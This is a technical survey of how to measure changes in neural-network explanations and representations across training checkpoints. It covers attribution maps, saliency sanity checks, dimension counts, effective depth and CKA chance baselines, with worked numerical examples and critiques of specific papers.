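Let $F(x)$ be the output we want to explain, such as the logit for one class. The simplest map is the gradient $\partial F/\partial x_i$, which measures how the output responds to a small change in part $i$ of the input. Gradient times input multiplies this by $x_i$. In a linear model, the result is exactly the amount that part $i$ adds to the output.

Both methods can fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so neither method gives $x$ any credit. Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input:

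$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, with $x'=0$, the average gradient is 0.5 and the score is $2\times0.5=1$. In general, the scores add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness.

All three methods depend only on the function from inputs to outputs, so two networks that compute the same function have the same maps. Sundararajan and colleagues call this implementation invariance and show that it can fail for layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that pass scores backward through the layers by special rules.

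The guarantee needs some care in language models because researchers usually differentiate with respect to embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens, and these are themselves parameters. Rotating the residual stream rotates the embeddings and their gradients too, which changes the scores of individual coordinates. Doubling the whole stream halves the gradients. In both cases, the sum of gradient times embedding over a token's coordinates stays the same, so it is comparable between checkpoints in a way that single coordinates and gradient norms are not. Integrated gradients with a zero reference vector can be summed in the same way.

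### Output scale and reference input

Suppose a model reads a three-token review, and gradient times input for the "positive" logit gives the scores $(2,-1,0.5)$. Further training then doubles all the logits, so the model ranks the classes in the same order but is more confident. The gradients also double, and the scores become $(4,-2,1)$. If the researcher divides each map by its largest absolute score, both maps become $(1,-0.5,0.25)$, which hides the doubling.

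The rescaled maps show the tokens' relative contributions, for example that the first token counts twice as much as the second and in the opposite direction, but not whether the first token affects the logit as strongly as before. Rescaling can also create spurious changes. If only the first score doubles, the map goes from $(2,-1,0.5)$ to $(4,-1,0.5)$, but the rescaled map goes from $(1,-0.5,0.25)$ to $(1,-0.25,0.125)$. The other two tokens appear to have lost half their influence, although their contributions have not changed.

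A simple remedy is to report two numbers. *XU-RS* (2026), which checks attributions for language models, uses cosine similarity to compare the pattern of two maps and relative Euclidean distance to capture differences in size. If every score doubles, the cosine similarity is 1, but the Euclidean distance between the maps equals the norm of the original map.

The direction of a trend can depend on which output the researcher explains. Suppose a two-class model gives the positive class a probability of $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and training doubles $z$ from 2 to 4. The probability rises from 0.88 to 0.98. The gradient of $z$ doubles, but the gradient of $p$ falls to about a third of its earlier value, because it equals the gradient of $z$ multiplied by $p(1-p)$. Two researchers who both computed their gradients correctly could therefore report opposite changes in the model's sensitivity to every word.

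Integrated gradients also depend on the reference input. For the linear model $F(x)=x_1+2x_2$ and the input $(3,1)$, a reference of $(0,0)$ gives the scores $(3,2)$ and a reference of $(2,0)$ gives $(1,2)$, which reverses the ranking. *TriGuard* (2025) measures how much a map changes when the reference is switched from a black image to a blurred copy of the input, and interprets a large change as a sign of brittle explanations. Doubling the logits doubles this distance, so comparing checkpoints would first require dividing it by the size of the maps.

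Using the same reference at every checkpoint does not fully solve the problem, because the model's output for the reference can change. Suppose the output for $x$ is 5 at both checkpoints, but the output for the reference rises from 0 to 3. By completeness, the scores add up to 5 at the first checkpoint and 2 at the second. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing a reference with an output near zero. A researcher comparing checkpoints has to verify this at each one.

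### Signed and absolute scores

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) provides the best-known evidence that the treatment of signs matters. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down. At each stage they compared the new map with the original by Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels. They did this with both absolute and signed values.

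For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the correlation of absolute values stayed high even with much of the network randomized, but the signed correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The plain gradient map changed substantially, as it should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave nearly the same map however much of the network was random.

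The two correlations differ because the input is a factor in both maps. For example, if four pixels have brightness 8, 4, 2 and 1, and a network's gradient at each pixel is either $+1$ or $-1$, the absolute values of gradient times input are 8, 4, 2 and 1 whatever the signs. The absolute rank correlation between any two such networks' maps is therefore 1. The signed correlation depends on those signs, and for any given network it averages zero over all 16 possible networks.

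Correlating absolute scores measures whether the large scores are in the same places, which may depend mostly on the image, while correlating signed scores measures whether the same pixels raise or lower the output. Researchers therefore need signed scores to claim that a model has begun to treat a word as evidence against a label. Absolute scores can support a claim about where the influential parts of the input are, but only if the researcher knows what correlation to expect for unrelated gradients.

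That null baseline can be well above zero. Adebayo and colleagues calibrated their measures by comparing maps with pure noise, which gave correlations near zero, but the noise did not share the input as a factor. In a note about the team's earlier workshop paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) multiplied the same handwritten digits by unrelated random vectors. Counting only the pixels that were not black, they found an average absolute rank correlation of 0.424 between the products. The correlation between maps from the trained and randomized networks settled at about the same value, so it was not evidence that the networks were similar.

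They also found that the black pixels had inflated the original results. With a black reference image, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero in any network, and nearly 80 percent of a typical digit image is black. If a share $p$ of the pixels score zero in both maps, and the remaining absolute scores are unrelated, the expected rank correlation in a large image is

$$\rho=\frac{3p}{3p+(1-p)^2},$$

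which is 0.98 for $p=0.8$. Padding tokens could produce the same false stability in text if they have zero scores and the researcher leaves them in the comparison.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raise a different objection, that the outcome of a randomization test depends on the data. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so even a random network may respond mostly to the digit, and a map highlighting it would be correct for both the trained and the random network. They therefore designed tasks where a trained network should rely on something that a random network would not single out. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they put two photographs side by side, with only one determining the label. On these tasks, the maps from guided backpropagation differed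 visibly between trained and random networks, so the method does respond to learning.

This weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but it does not justify using the absolute rank correlation. Yona and Greenfeld tested only guided backpropagation and the plain gradient, and judged the maps by eye. Their argument matters for comparing checkpoints because it concerns the choice of test inputs. If every input contains one obvious cue, the maps can remain stable while the model changes substantially. Inputs with several competing cues make it possible for the maps to show a change in which cues the model relies on.

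### A cosine between average maps

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose an index of how stable explanations are, with one component, ERI-M, for changes between checkpoints. For an input $x$, they define it as

$$\text{ERI-M}(x)=\frac{1}{1+\Delta(x)},$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the average distance between the attribution vectors for $x$ at consecutive checkpoints. A value of 1 means that the explanation did not change. With ordinary Euclidean distance, this score depends on the output scale. If $\Delta=1$, the score is 0.5, and doubling the logits at every checkpoint reduces it to 0.33.

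Their main checkpoint experiment uses a different statistic under the same name. They average the attribution vectors over inputs at each checkpoint and take the cosine between consecutive averages. The model is a forecasting LSTM, a type of recurrent network, trained from ten random starting points. They describe the values as typically 0.85 or higher and conclude that explanations evolve smoothly. The ten reported values range from 0.811 to 0.949, with two below 0.85, and average 0.897, although the paper gives 0.908. The values are also somewhat favorable because the procedure selected each checkpoint partly for its high ERI-M.

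Two vectors with a cosine of 0.85 are about 32 degrees apart, and if they have equal length, their difference is 55 percent as long as either one. *XU-RS* requires a median cosine of at least 0.99 when it repeats an attribution on the same model and prompt with different random samples. That requirement tests numerical precision, so a changing model need not meet it, but it suggests that maps with a cosine of 0.85 can differ substantially. A component shared by all the maps can also keep the cosine high.

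The averaging is a more serious problem. Suppose a model forecasts electricity demand from temperature and the previous day's demand, and has these attributions on two days:

| Input | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | $(5,-3)$ | $(-3,5)$ | −0.88 |
| Day 2 | $(-3,5)$ | $(5,-3)$ | −0.88 |
| Average of both days | $(1,1)$ | $(1,1)$ | 1 |

The explanation for each day has almost reversed, but the average has not changed. If these are integrated gradients and the output for the reference is zero, the forecast is 2 on both days at both checkpoints, so comparing the forecasts would not reveal the change either.

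Averaging can also produce a spurious change. If the attributions for two inputs are $(10,0)$ and $(-10,1)$ at the earlier checkpoint and $(11,0)$ and $(-10,0)$ at the later one, each attribution keeps nearly the same direction, with cosines of 1 and 0.995. But the averages are $(0,0.5)$ and $(0.5,0)$, whose cosine is 0. Comparing the maps input by input and then averaging the similarities avoids both errors and is closer to the paper's formal definition. Averaging by position also makes little sense for text, because the seventh token is a different word in each sentence.

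Comparing only consecutive checkpoints can hide gradual change. If an attribution vector turns by 18 degrees in the same direction at every step, the cosine similarity between consecutive checkpoints is always about 0.95, but after five steps the vector is at a right angle to where it started. Saving checkpoints more often would make these similarities even higher. Comparing every checkpoint with the first or last one would reveal the turn.

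The paper's other checkpoint figures are hard to interpret. Its main comparison lists 0.93 for integrated gradients on Norwegian electricity data as drift, where higher means less stable, but the later discussion presents the same figure as reliability. If it were drift, the formula would give a reliability of only 0.52. Another entry in the comparison is −0.29, which cannot be a distance, so the figures are probably similarities. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that a method that gives the same explanation for every input and every model gets a perfect score, and they recommend pairing the index with a test of usefulness.

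### Attributions and known changes in behavior

To test whether a stability score detects real changes, researchers need a change they can confirm without the attributions. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (Dhayalkar, 2026) nearly meets this requirement by planting a shortcut. Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small language models on two classification tasks for five epochs, or passes through the data. In one version, 80 percent of the training examples began with an artificial token that revealed the label.

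After each epoch, Dhayalkar computed gradient times input on 500 validation examples, took absolute values, and rescaled each map to sum to 1. Drift is one minus the Spearman correlation between an example's maps at consecutive epochs, averaged over the examples. The "reasoning stabilization point" is the first epoch when the average drift over two successive epochs is no higher than the run's median drift. It fell at epoch 3 in every run, with or without the shortcut, which Dhayalkar interprets as a sign that the models settle early on stable evidence.

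However, the definition guarantees this result whenever drift falls steadily. Five epochs give four drift values, $D_2>D_3>D_4>D_5$, whose median is $(D_3+D_4)/2$. The average over the first window, $(D_2+D_3)/2$, is above the median, and the average over the second, $(D_3+D_4)/2$, equals it. The stabilization point is therefore epoch 3 whether drift falls from 0.40 to 0.05 or only from 0.40 to 0.37. A fixed threshold, set from the drift between repeated runs, would make the stabilization point informative.

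The planted shortcut did show up in a different statistic, the share of total attribution on the artificial token, which peaked near epoch 3 while accuracy on clean text stayed high. However, a researcher can compute this share only after identifying the suspicious token, and the validation examples used to measure drift did not contain it. The share also ignores the sign of each attribution and can fall because other tokens gain influence. Swapping the two artificial tokens at each epoch and counting how many predictions flip would directly measure the model's reliance on them and show whether the share tracks it.

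*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares attributions with a measured change in a larger model, Olmo-3-7B-Think. Tan, Zhang and colleagues collected cases where the model failed to follow an instruction at an early checkpoint, 1,000 steps into supervised fine-tuning. For each case, they identified the wrong token that the model preferred and an alternative that would have led to a correct answer. They used a form of relevance propagation to divide the difference between the two logits among the tokens of the text, so that a positive score means a token contributed to the mistake.

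Over later checkpoints, the logit differences fell steadily, and the relevance scores fell with them. Relevance dropped most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, with another drop between steps 8,000 and 10,000. The team concludes that training corrected the failures through systematic shifts in attribution, and proposes using attributions to monitor training.

The agreement between the two trends is weaker evidence than it seems, because relevance propagation divides up the logit difference. If that difference falls from 3 to −1, the total relevance should fall too. The link is not exact, because the team relaxes the requirement that scores add up and rescales each map by its largest score, but we should still expect similar trends. The breakdown by type of text is more informative, because the logit difference alone could not have shown it. Relevance fell in sharp steps for the task description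 and the answer so far, but more gradually for the instruction itself.

The way the cases were chosen probably contributed to the first drop as well. Tan and colleagues picked examples that the checkpoint at step 1,000 got wrong, so another checkpoint of equal ability would probably do better on them on average. Collecting failures at the final checkpoint too, and following those cases back through earlier checkpoints, would show how much of the drop comes from selection rather than training.

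## Counting the dimensions a model uses

The activations at one layer of a language model have thousands of coordinates, but they may vary mostly along far fewer directions. Researchers count these directions because the count can change in ways that the training loss does not. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) followed checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2, another family of open models. The loss fell steadily, but the number of dimensions collapsed, then grew two- to threefold, and shrank again. The models' tendency to reproduce short word sequences from the training data peaked near the end of the growth, and most of the improvement on factual questions came during the final decline.

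Researchers use the word "dimension" for at least three quantities. A component count is the number of directions that pass some cutoff. Effective rank weights every direction by its share of the variance, so it can be a fraction. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the possibly curved surface where the activations lie. A spiral wire has three dimensions by the first two measures, but its intrinsic dimension is 1.

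### Several counts from one spectrum

Let $X$ hold $n$ activations, one per row, after subtracting their mean. The covariance matrix is $S=\frac1n X^\top X$, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$, the spectrum, are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions called principal components. Suppose the eigenvalues are 6, 3 and 1. The matrix has rank 3, but the two largest components already hold 90 percent of the variance, so a 90 percent cutoff gives a component count of 2. The participation ratio is

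$$\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}=\frac{10^2}{36+9+1}\approx2.17 .$$

Li and colleagues use an effective rank based on entropy, $\exp(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the share of variance in component $i$. Here the effective rank is 2.45. If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio and the effective rank both equal $D$.

A rotation of the activations leaves the eigenvalues alone, and a uniform rescaling cancels, so all these counts have the invariance that a comparison requires. But their values also depend on how much data the researcher collects. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that small samples bias the participation ratio downward. If the researcher records every coordinate, the estimate $\hat\gamma$ from $P$ inputs is roughly related to the true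 value $\gamma$ by

$$\frac1{\hat\gamma}\approx\frac1\gamma+\frac1P .$$

With 200 inputs, a true value of 100 gives an estimate of 67, and a true value of 200 gives 100. This doubling between checkpoints would look like a 50 percent rise, even if both checkpoints are measured on the same inputs. Chun and colleagues provide a corrected estimator that removes most of this bias.

Noise has the opposite effect. If ten directions in a stream of width 1,000 have variance 1 and the others have none, the participation ratio is 10. Adding noise with variance 0.01 in every direction raises it to 39. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes this problem for activations averaged over a limited number of contexts, and reports that the variance behind the noise differed by a factor of 700 between random seeds. To correct for the noise, the paper splits the contexts into two halves and uses the covariance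 between them, because independent noise in the two halves cancels on average.

Even an accurate count of high-variance directions doesn't measure how many directions a model needs. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten largest components of Pythia-1B's activations, its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell from 83.8 to 22.5 percent. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 84.9 percent.

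Intrinsic dimension is harder to estimate. The usual methods compare each point's distances to its nearest neighbors. The number of points within a radius $r$ grows roughly as $r^d$ in $d$ dimensions, so when $d$ is large, the second neighbor is hardly farther away than the first. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proves that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next if each layer stretches distances by at most a bounded factor. Yet the estimates typically rise through the early layers, including in Pythia-6.9B. The error must therefore differ between layers, so even relative comparisons of these estimates are unreliable.

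The proof doesn't cover two checkpoints, because neither computes its activations from the other's, so a rise during training could be real. But there is no reason to expect the error to stay constant over training. The exact dimension is also uninformative for text, because there are finitely many prompts of a given length and a finite set of points has dimension zero. The estimates describe the pattern of distances at a particular scale, which a few unusual points can alter. Earlier estimates for tables of token embeddings grew from 25 in Pythia-410M to 122 in Pythia-12B. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) finds that this growth with model size disappears when tokens with unusually short vectors are removed.

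### Parallel analysis and the choice of axes

A component count needs a cutoff, and 90 percent of the variance is an arbitrary one. Parallel analysis, a method from factor analysis, derives a cutoff for each component from the data. It shuffles each column of $X$ separately, which keeps each coordinate's values but breaks the correlations between coordinates. After many shuffles, it sets the cutoff for the $k$-th largest eigenvalue at a high percentile, usually the 95th, of the $k$-th largest eigenvalues from the shuffled data. It then keeps the observed components in order, starting with the largest eigenvalue, until one does not exceed its cutoff.

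Karasan shows that this count depends on the axes. Shuffling a column does not change its variance, so the diagonal of $S$ stays the same, but the off-diagonal entries average to zero. A rotation preserves the eigenvalues of $S$ but can change its diagonal. The table shows a covariance matrix before and after a 45-degree rotation.

| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance matrix | $\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$ |
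| Observed eigenvalues | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Average covariance after shuffling | $\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$ |
| Components kept | 0 | 1 |

On the original axes, every shuffle has a largest eigenvalue of at least 3, so the observed eigenvalue of 3 cannot exceed the cutoff. On the rotated axes, with 101 activations, the cutoff is about 2.4, so the first component passes. RMSNorm permits this rotation. For LayerNorm, which permits fewer rotations, Karasan gives a separate example in which the count also changes from 0 to 1.

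Parallel analysis detects correlation between coordinates. This suits a questionnaire, where each coordinate is a question and a psychologist wants to explain why the answers correlate. The axes of a residual stream have no such meaning for the model's function, and a strong component that lies along one axis produces no correlation to detect.

Standardizing the coordinates, by dividing each by its standard deviation, does not solve the problem. Every diagonal entry becomes 1 whichever axes are used, but the observed eigenvalues then depend on the axes. In the example, they become 1 and 1 on the original axes, and 1.5 and 0.5 on the rotated ones.

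A better shuffling method cannot fix this. Karasan proves that no reference procedure that uses only the observed matrix $X$ can simultaneously preserve the exact set of values in every coordinate, rotate along with the data, and change the covariance matrix. Any direction can be rotated onto a coordinate axis, so a procedure that meets the first two conditions must preserve the set of values along every direction. Those values determine the whole set of points. The reference is therefore the original data with its rows reordered, which has the same covariance matrix.

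One way to avoid this problem is to drop a requirement. In the example, random Gaussian data with the same total variance, spread equally over all directions, has an average covariance of $\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$ on both sets of axes, so with enough data the count is 1 on both. However, this reference no longer reproduces the distribution of each coordinate, including features such as a few extreme values. A procedure could also use outside data. The proof requires all rotations, so it covers RMSNorm models but not LayerNorm models.

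### Rotating five models

Karasan tested the practical effect on a method that judges whether a retrieved text contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The method uses parallel analysis to select the main components of the text's activations, scores how much of the answer's activations they capture, and compares the score with a fixed threshold. The test covered five models with up to about 1.7 billion parameters and questions from three domains: financial filings, research papers and general multi-document questions. Karasan gave each model its own five rotations and reused them across the domains, so the 75 comparisons come from 25 distinct rotations. Each comparison used 100 texts, half of them with the evidence removed.

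Rotation left the models' outputs unchanged apart from rounding error, but in the median comparison it changed the component count for 79 percent of the texts and the decision for 26 percent. Rerunning the analysis on four of the models with new random shuffles but no rotation changed 74 of 1,200 counts and none of the decisions, so random variation between shuffles does not explain the effect.

The full method standardizes the coordinates, so these figures reflect changes in both the reference and the spectrum. To isolate the effect of the reference, Karasan repeated the test on the four RMSNorm models with one rotation each, subtracting the mean but not standardizing. The observed spectrum then stayed the same, but the count still changed for 1,141 of 1,200 texts.

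The count usually changed little. In the main experiment, where it was typically 39 components, the median change was 2 and the largest was 12. A fall from 39 to 15 between checkpoints would be too large to attribute to rotations like these, although the theory permits other rotations with larger effects. The decisions probably changed so often because the two kinds of text had overlapping scores, which left many texts close to the threshold. A randomly chosen text with evidence outscored one without it only about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

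Karasan also tried two scores that do not depend on the axes. One keeps the smallest set of components that holds 90 percent of the variance, and the other keeps every component but gives less weight to those with little variance. Rotation changed both scores by less than one part in ten million. The first score ranked a text with evidence above one without it 69.7 percent of the time and the second 71.2 percent, compared with 70.3 percent for parallel analysis, so making the score independent of the axes reduced accuracy little, if at all. The model's probability for the answer did about as well, at 68.9 percent.

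All of this concerns rotated copies of one model, not successive checkpoints. Whether parallel analysis misleads in practice depends on how far training rotates the activations relative to the axes, and the evidence from late checkpoints is that coordinates mostly stay in place. The risk is clearest when a compression tool has rotated the stream in one of the two checkpoints. For any other pair, counting components by their share of the variance removes the need to know how far training rotated the activations.

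### Which tokens enter the count

The choice of activations can affect the dimension count more than the choice of formula. In many language models, the first token of a text has an activation hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others. Suppose a text has 100 tokens whose activations are all at right angles to one another, and the first has length 100 while the others have length 1. The participation ratio, computed without subtracting the mean, is 1.02 with the first token and 99 without it.

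Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that one sufficiently long activation must compress the spectrum in this way. They also confirmed the cause in LLaMA3 8B by removing the feed-forward layer's contribution that makes the first token's activation so long. The normalized entropy of the spectrum, which is low when a few directions dominate, then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

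Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that in Pythia checkpoints, the first token's vector became long and entropy dropped at about the same time, around step 1,000, and both changes persisted. Li and colleagues reported that Pythia's effective rank grew for a long stretch of training before shrinking. The two results are compatible because they measure different vectors. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues computed a spectrum over all the tokens of one text, including the first, while Li and colleagues used only the last token of each of many texts. A claim that Pythia's representation "compressed" during training is therefore incomplete without the token positions used in the calculation.

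### Effective depth over training

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, apply the idea of an effective number to layers, asking how many distinct states the residual stream passes through. For a model with $L$ layers, they define

$$D_{\text{eff}}=\frac{L}{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}(1-k/L)\,\rho(k)},$$

where $\rho(k)$ is the average similarity, by CKA, of layers that are $k$ apart. With two layers, this is $2/(1+\rho(1))$, which is 2 if the layers are unrelated and 1 if they arrange the inputs identically.

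Low effective depths are normal, because each layer only adds to what the stream already contains. If two layers add unrelated updates with the same covariance, the similarity between the resulting states is ½ and the effective depth is 4/3. For $L$ layers, the same assumption gives an effective depth of $2L/(L+1)$, which is always below 2. Gahtan and colleagues therefore report the gap, the percentage by which a model's effective depth falls below this reference. The gap is larger when the layers are more similar.

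The gap in Pythia-1.4B fell from about 44 percent at 2 billion training tokens to 26 percent at 300 billion, as if its layers were becoming more distinct. In three OLMo-2 models it stayed near 40 percent. These figures average the activations over all positions in each text, so a first token with a very long activation vector can influence them. The table shows how the gap in the finished models changes after scaling every token's activation to length 1 before averaging, or using only the second token.

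| Finished model | Gap, all positions | Gap, tokens scaled to length 1 | Gap, second token only | Peak relative length of first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 26.0% | 41.8% | 14.1% | 24.6 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 40.4% | 40.3% | 30.7% | 2.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 41.2% | 41.1% | 34.5% | 1.5 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 39.7% | 39.8% | 34.7% | 1.5 |

Gahtan and colleagues conclude that the gap persists under these controls, since it remains positive in all four models. But Pythia's downward trend may not. Scaling the tokens brings the finished Pythia model level with OLMo-2, and if scaling left the early value near 44 percent, the decline would shrink from 18 points to about 2. The timing is also consistent with this explanation, because 2 billion tokens is about step 1,000 of Pythia's training, when the long first token appears in the two Pythia models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tracked. Gahtan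 and colleagues report these controls for the finished Pythia model but not for its earlier checkpoints, so the cause of the decline is still unknown. Using the second token alone doesn't settle the question, because that token's activation reflects only two tokens of text.

Scaling hardly affects the OLMo-2 models, so their flat curves probably do not depend on long tokens. However, OLMo-2-13B has a gap of about 41 percent with random weights and 40 percent after training on 5 trillion tokens. The statistic barely distinguishes the trained model from an untrained one, so the stable gap is weak evidence that OLMo-2's representations settled early.

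## Centered kernel alignment between checkpoints

Gahtan and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare layers within one model. Researchers also use it to compare the same layer at two checkpoints, for instance to find out when a representation stops changing or how much fine-tuning has altered it. CKA ignores rotations and uniform rescaling, so it avoids the problems that affect raw coordinates. But unrelated activations often have a CKA far above zero, and this baseline can change during training. Two checkpoints can also have a high CKA even though the model's abilities have changed.

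### Linear CKA and its alternatives

Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of the same $n$ inputs at two checkpoints, one input per row, after subtracting the mean of each column. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The same quantity has a simpler description in terms of $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$, the tables of inner products between inputs at the two checkpoints. The numerator equals $\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}$, so CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors. It is high when the pairs of inputs with large inner products at one checkpoint also have large inner products at the other.

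Suppose a model reads four reviews: a positive and a negative one in French, then a positive and a negative one in English. At the earlier checkpoint their activations, the rows of $X$, are $(3,1)$, $(3,-1)$, $(-3,1)$ and $(-3,-1)$, so the languages lie far apart and the sentiments close together. At the later checkpoint the activations, the rows of $Y$, are $(1,3)$, $(1,-3)$, $(-1,3)$ and $(-1,-3)$, and sentiment is now the larger difference. The matrices $X^\top X$, $Y^\top Y$ and $X^\top Y$ are all diagonal, with entries 36 and 4, 4 and 36, and 12 and 12 respectively. CKA is therefore $(144+144)/(36^2+4^2)=288/1312\approx0.22$.

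Three other measures are common. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the pair of directions, one in each representation, along which the inputs' scores correlate most strongly, repeats this for further pairs, and averages the correlations. Procrustes distance is the distance that remains after rotating one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible. Neighbor overlap is the average share of an input's $k$ nearest neighbors that are the same in both representations. The table applies all four measures to the reviews. Each set of activations is scaled to a total squared length of 1 before the Procrustes calculation, so the squared distance can range from 0 to 2.

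| Change from the earlier checkpoint | CKA | Mean CCA correlation | Squared Procrustes distance | Neighbor overlap, $k=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate and double all activations | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Double the second coordinate | 0.95 | 1 | 0.07 | 1 |
| Make sentiment the larger difference | 0.22 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |

CCA is 1 in every row because no invertible linear map changes it, so it can support claims about newly trained linear probes but not about which inputs lie close together. Neighbor overlap depends only on which inputs are each input's nearest neighbors. Doubling the second coordinate left those neighbors the same, so the overlap did not change.

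CKA became popular largely because it detected similarities that other measures missed. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) reports that Kornblith and colleagues compared networks that differed only in their random initialization and found that CKA matched the corresponding layers, while several common alternatives did not.

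### The score of unrelated activations

To interpret the sentiment example's CKA of 0.22, we need to know what score to expect by chance. We can estimate this by shuffling the four reviews' activations at the later checkpoint, so that they no longer belong to the right reviews. The average CKA over all possible shuffles is 0.41, so the sentiment example scores below chance.

To find the chance level in a realistic case, suppose $X$ and $Y$ each contain values for $n$ inputs and $d$ coordinates, all drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. We can then calculate the expected size of each part of the formula.

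Each entry of $X^\top Y$ is a sum of about $n$ products of unrelated numbers. Its average is zero, but its average square is about $n$. There are $d^2$ entries, so the numerator is about $nd^2$.

In $X^\top X$, each of the $d$ diagonal entries is a sum of squares and comes to about $n$. Together they contribute $dn^2$ to the squared norm. The roughly $d^2$ other entries have an average square of about $n$ and contribute $d^2n$. The squared norm is therefore about $nd(n+d)$, and so is the denominator of CKA, because $Y^\top Y$ has the same expected size. This gives

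$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd(n+d)}=\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

For a stream of width 4,096, the chance level is 0.80 with 1,000 inputs, 0.50 with 4,096 inputs, and 0.05 with about 78,000. Murphy and colleagues cite a formula for matrices of two different widths. When the widths are equal, it becomes $d/(n+d+1)$, which gives practically the same values.

The chance level is high because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Each input then has a large inner product with itself and small ones with all the others, so $K$ and $L$ are both close to multiples of the identity matrix. The cosine between two such matrices is close to 1, whatever the inputs are.

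Debiased CKA corrects for this by leaving out the diagonals of the two tables and adjusting the remaining terms so that unrelated data give an average numerator of zero. When Murphy and colleagues compared a 1,024-by-1,024 random matrix with other random matrices of up to 250,000 columns, ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near zero.

They also compared two image-recognition networks with brain recordings from people viewing the same images. For magnetic recordings (MEG), ordinary CKA was the same whether each image was paired with its own recording or a random one, and debiased CKA was about zero in both cases. For fMRI scans, debiased CKA was slightly positive with the correct pairing and zero with shuffled scans. Without the shuffled control, a reader could have concluded from the ordinary scores that both networks represented images much as the brain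 does.

### Effective dimension and the chance level

Two checkpoints of one run have the same width, so it might seem that the chance level cancels when a researcher compares scores over training. But the calculation above assumed equal variance in every direction. If the variance is unequal, the same steps lead to

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{D}{n+D},$$

where $D$ is the participation ratio, the effective number of dimensions defined in the previous section. A real representation with width 4,096 may have a participation ratio of 50, in which case the chance level for 1,000 inputs is 0.05, not 0.80. Since the participation ratio can change during training, the chance level can too.

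We can calculate the chance level directly from the data. If $\hat D_X$ and $\hat D_Y$ are the participation ratios measured on the $n$ inputs, without any correction for sample size, the average of linear CKA over all shuffles is exactly

$$\frac{\sqrt{\hat D_X\hat D_Y}}{n-1}.$$

This holds for any activations, because averaging $L$ over all shuffles gives a table with one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else. In the example with four reviews, both participation ratios are 1.22, and $1.22/3$ is the 0.41 given earlier.

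The chance level also raises the score of activations that really are related. Let $r$ be the CKA that we would measure with unlimited inputs. Suppose the activations at both checkpoints spread their variance equally over $D$ directions, and each activation is a mixture of a part that the checkpoints share and an independent random part. With $n$ inputs, the measured value is then about

$$r+(1-r)\,\frac{D}{n+D}.$$

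Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove the extreme case of this model. With a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows, even if the checkpoints share only a small part of their activations.

The table shows the effect with 200 inputs.

| Effective dimension | Chance level | CKA with unlimited inputs | Measured CKA |
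|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

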